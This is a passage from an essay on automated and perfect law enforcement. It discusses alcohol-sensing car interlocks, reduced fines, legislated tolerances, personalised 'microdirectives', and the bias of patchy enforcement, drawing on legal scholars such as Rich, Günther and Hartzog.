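Whether strict enforcement gets a bad law changed depends on who breaks it. Fresno dropped its automated fines after about one household in seven had received one. Speed limits would probably change quickly too if every driver were fined for every breach. But the sodomy laws affected a minority that many voters disliked, and stricter enforcement would have silenced the people best placed to argue for repeal. Perfect enforcement is therefore most dangerous when applied to laws that most people don't want to break.

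Brownsword and Harel add that a government can learn from frequent violations that a rule is too burdensome. A system that records every breach would provide this information more reliably than the police do, but one that prevents every breach would eliminate it, because a rule that nobody can break looks the same in the records as one that everybody accepts.

### An alcohol sensor in every car

Drunk driving is the hardest case for anyone who opposes perfect enforcement. Rich examined a sensor that the US government and the car industry were developing to measure a driver's alcohol level from the breath or through the skin, without the tube that existing interlocks require. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. Police made more than 1.4 million arrests for drunk driving in 2010.

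Hardly anyone thinks society benefits from some drunk driving. Keeping some inefficiency in enforcement, for example by switching the sensors off on random days, would kill people. Günther (2026) criticises perfect enforcement by AI in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, but concedes that it would be difficult to object to cars that obey speed limits or refuse to start for a drunk driver.

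The sensor would still need safeguards. If Americans start their cars 500 million times a day and the sensor wrongly blocks one start in a million, it would strand 500 sober drivers a day, some of them in dangerous places. Rich accepts that, close to the legal limit, it may be better to block a few lawful journeys than to allow a few unlawful ones. This reverses Blackstone's preference for letting the guilty go free rather than punishing the innocent, but the sensor doesn't convict anyone, and most of the people it blocks can find another way home.

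Rich also considers a man who has been drinking when his pregnant wife needs to get to hospital. An emergency bypass would let him drive, but drunk people judge emergencies badly, and many would misuse it. If the bypass alerted the police, they would have to investigate every use. Having no bypass might also persuade the husband to stay sober when the baby is due. Rich regards these arguments as serious but not conclusive.

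A bypass that alerts the police seems worth trying, because a drunk driver who uses it is at least easier to find than one whose car has no sensor. The car could also delete its readings after a short time, since a record of someone's drinking would interest insurers and advertisers. Neither safeguard makes the system worse at stopping drunk drivers just for the sake of inefficiency.

Public opinion may be a greater obstacle. In the 1970s, the government briefly required new cars to have a device that prevented them from starting until the driver had fastened the seatbelt. After a public outcry, Congress forbade the requirement. An alcohol sensor might be more acceptable because it protects other people, whereas not wearing a seatbelt mainly endangers the driver. The police would still have to look for drunk drivers, because those who defeated the sensor would probably be the most determined.

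### Changing the law instead

The simplest alternative to keeping enforcement inefficient is to lower the penalty. If cameras catch every speeding driver instead of 1 in 100, a $2 fine costs drivers as much on average as the old $200 fine. It is also fairer, because 100 drivers each pay $2 for the same offence, instead of one paying $200 and the rest paying nothing.

This method has limits. Collecting $2 may cost more than $2, although an agency could combine fines into one monthly bill. A criminal conviction can't be divided by 100, so the legislature would have to replace it with something milder. Legislators would also have to act, and they have a reason to delay if the government relies on the money from $200 fines. *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes a machine called "the Watcher" that instantly reports almost every crime. The essay considers whether legislators would respond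 by cutting penalties or legalising minor offences, and doubts that the law would improve.

The legislature could also write a tolerance into the law, such as 5 miles per hour above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues worry that a state that detects violations and openly ignores them will undermine respect for the law. They suggest that inefficiency might avoid the problem "without having to set principles of forgiveness in stone". A published tolerance can also become the new rule, as happened with baseball's automated strike zone.

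That may be a good thing. A limit of 60 that applies to everyone is easier to defend than a limit of 55 that the police enforce when they feel like it, and voters can see it and ask for a different one. Inefficient enforcement avoids deciding what to forgive only by leaving the decision to chance or to individual officers. Explicit tolerances work well for anything a machine can measure, but badly for excuses, because nobody can list all the good reasons for speeding in advance.

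Smith, Michael and Ehsani (2024) take a similar approach to traffic law. They expect automated and private enforcement to increase enforcement dramatically, and they propose principles for ideal enforcement. A legislature could turn this approach into a rule by barring agencies from automating the enforcement of an offence until the legislature has reviewed its penalty and exceptions.

A more ambitious idea is to make the law precise enough to enforce perfectly. Günther discusses a proposal by Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett for "microdirectives", instructions that software would calculate for each person and situation. A driver with 12 years' experience might have a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a particular rainy afternoon. In principle, the software could raise the limit for a driver on the way to hospital. This would address the complaint that general rules fit some cases badly.

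Günther has two main objections. If everyone has a different rule that only the state can see, people can't compare their treatment or protest together. They may also lose the habit of making moral judgements if machines always tell them what to do or do it for them. The first objection is strong, because a driver who thinks a limit of 51.2 is unfair can't tell what limit her neighbour received. The second is more speculative. A car that keeps to the speed limit still leaves its driver plenty of other moral decisions, and Günther accepts that the danger is a matter of degree.

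### Who escapes under patchy enforcement

Inefficient enforcement doesn't benefit everyone equally. Suppose the police catch 1 speeding driver in 50 in a poor neighbourhood and 1 in 200 in a rich one. Drivers in the poor neighbourhood pay four times as many fines for the same behaviour, and lawmakers may never notice because they live in the rich one. They would probably take more interest in the size of the fines if they were fined every time they broke the speed limit.

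Indeterminacy has the same weakness. An officer who can forgive a driver with a good excuse can also forgive one who reminds him of his son. Hartzog and colleagues admit that their approach "will often mean preserving police discretion, which has acknowledged problems". They cite Joh on the harm that biased stops do to minority communities, and advise anyone applying the principle to consider the advantages of eliminating discretion in some areas. An agency therefore can't use the principle alone to decide whether to keep a particular officer's discretion or remove it.

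A government that wants to enforce a law only part of the time can choose the cases at random. It could switch each camera on for a random tenth of the hours in a month. Nine out of ten speeding drivers would still escape, but this would remove much of the old system's bias, because no officer would choose who was caught and drivers would face the same risk in neighbourhoods with the same number of cameras. Officials could then consider excuses from the drivers who were caught and record why they accepted or rejected each one.

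Even random leniency is hard to justify to a victim. Brownsword and Harel cite the philosopher Antony Duff's argument that the state should hold people to account for serious public wrongs and condemn what they did. Someone whose child was hit by a speeding car will not be consoled to learn that the speed camera was off to give society some relief from perfect enforcement.

The offender is sometimes the more powerful party, although most discussions of perfect enforcement imagine an ordinary citizen facing a powerful state. Suppose software could compare every employer's payroll with its workers' hours and detect every case of illegal underpayment. The old system caught few of these employers because inspectors were expensive and workers were afraid to complain, and that inefficiency is not worth keeping. An official should still check the findings and hear the employer's explanation before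 imposing a penalty, since the records may be wrong. But once the official is satisfied that the workers are owed money, they should all get it.
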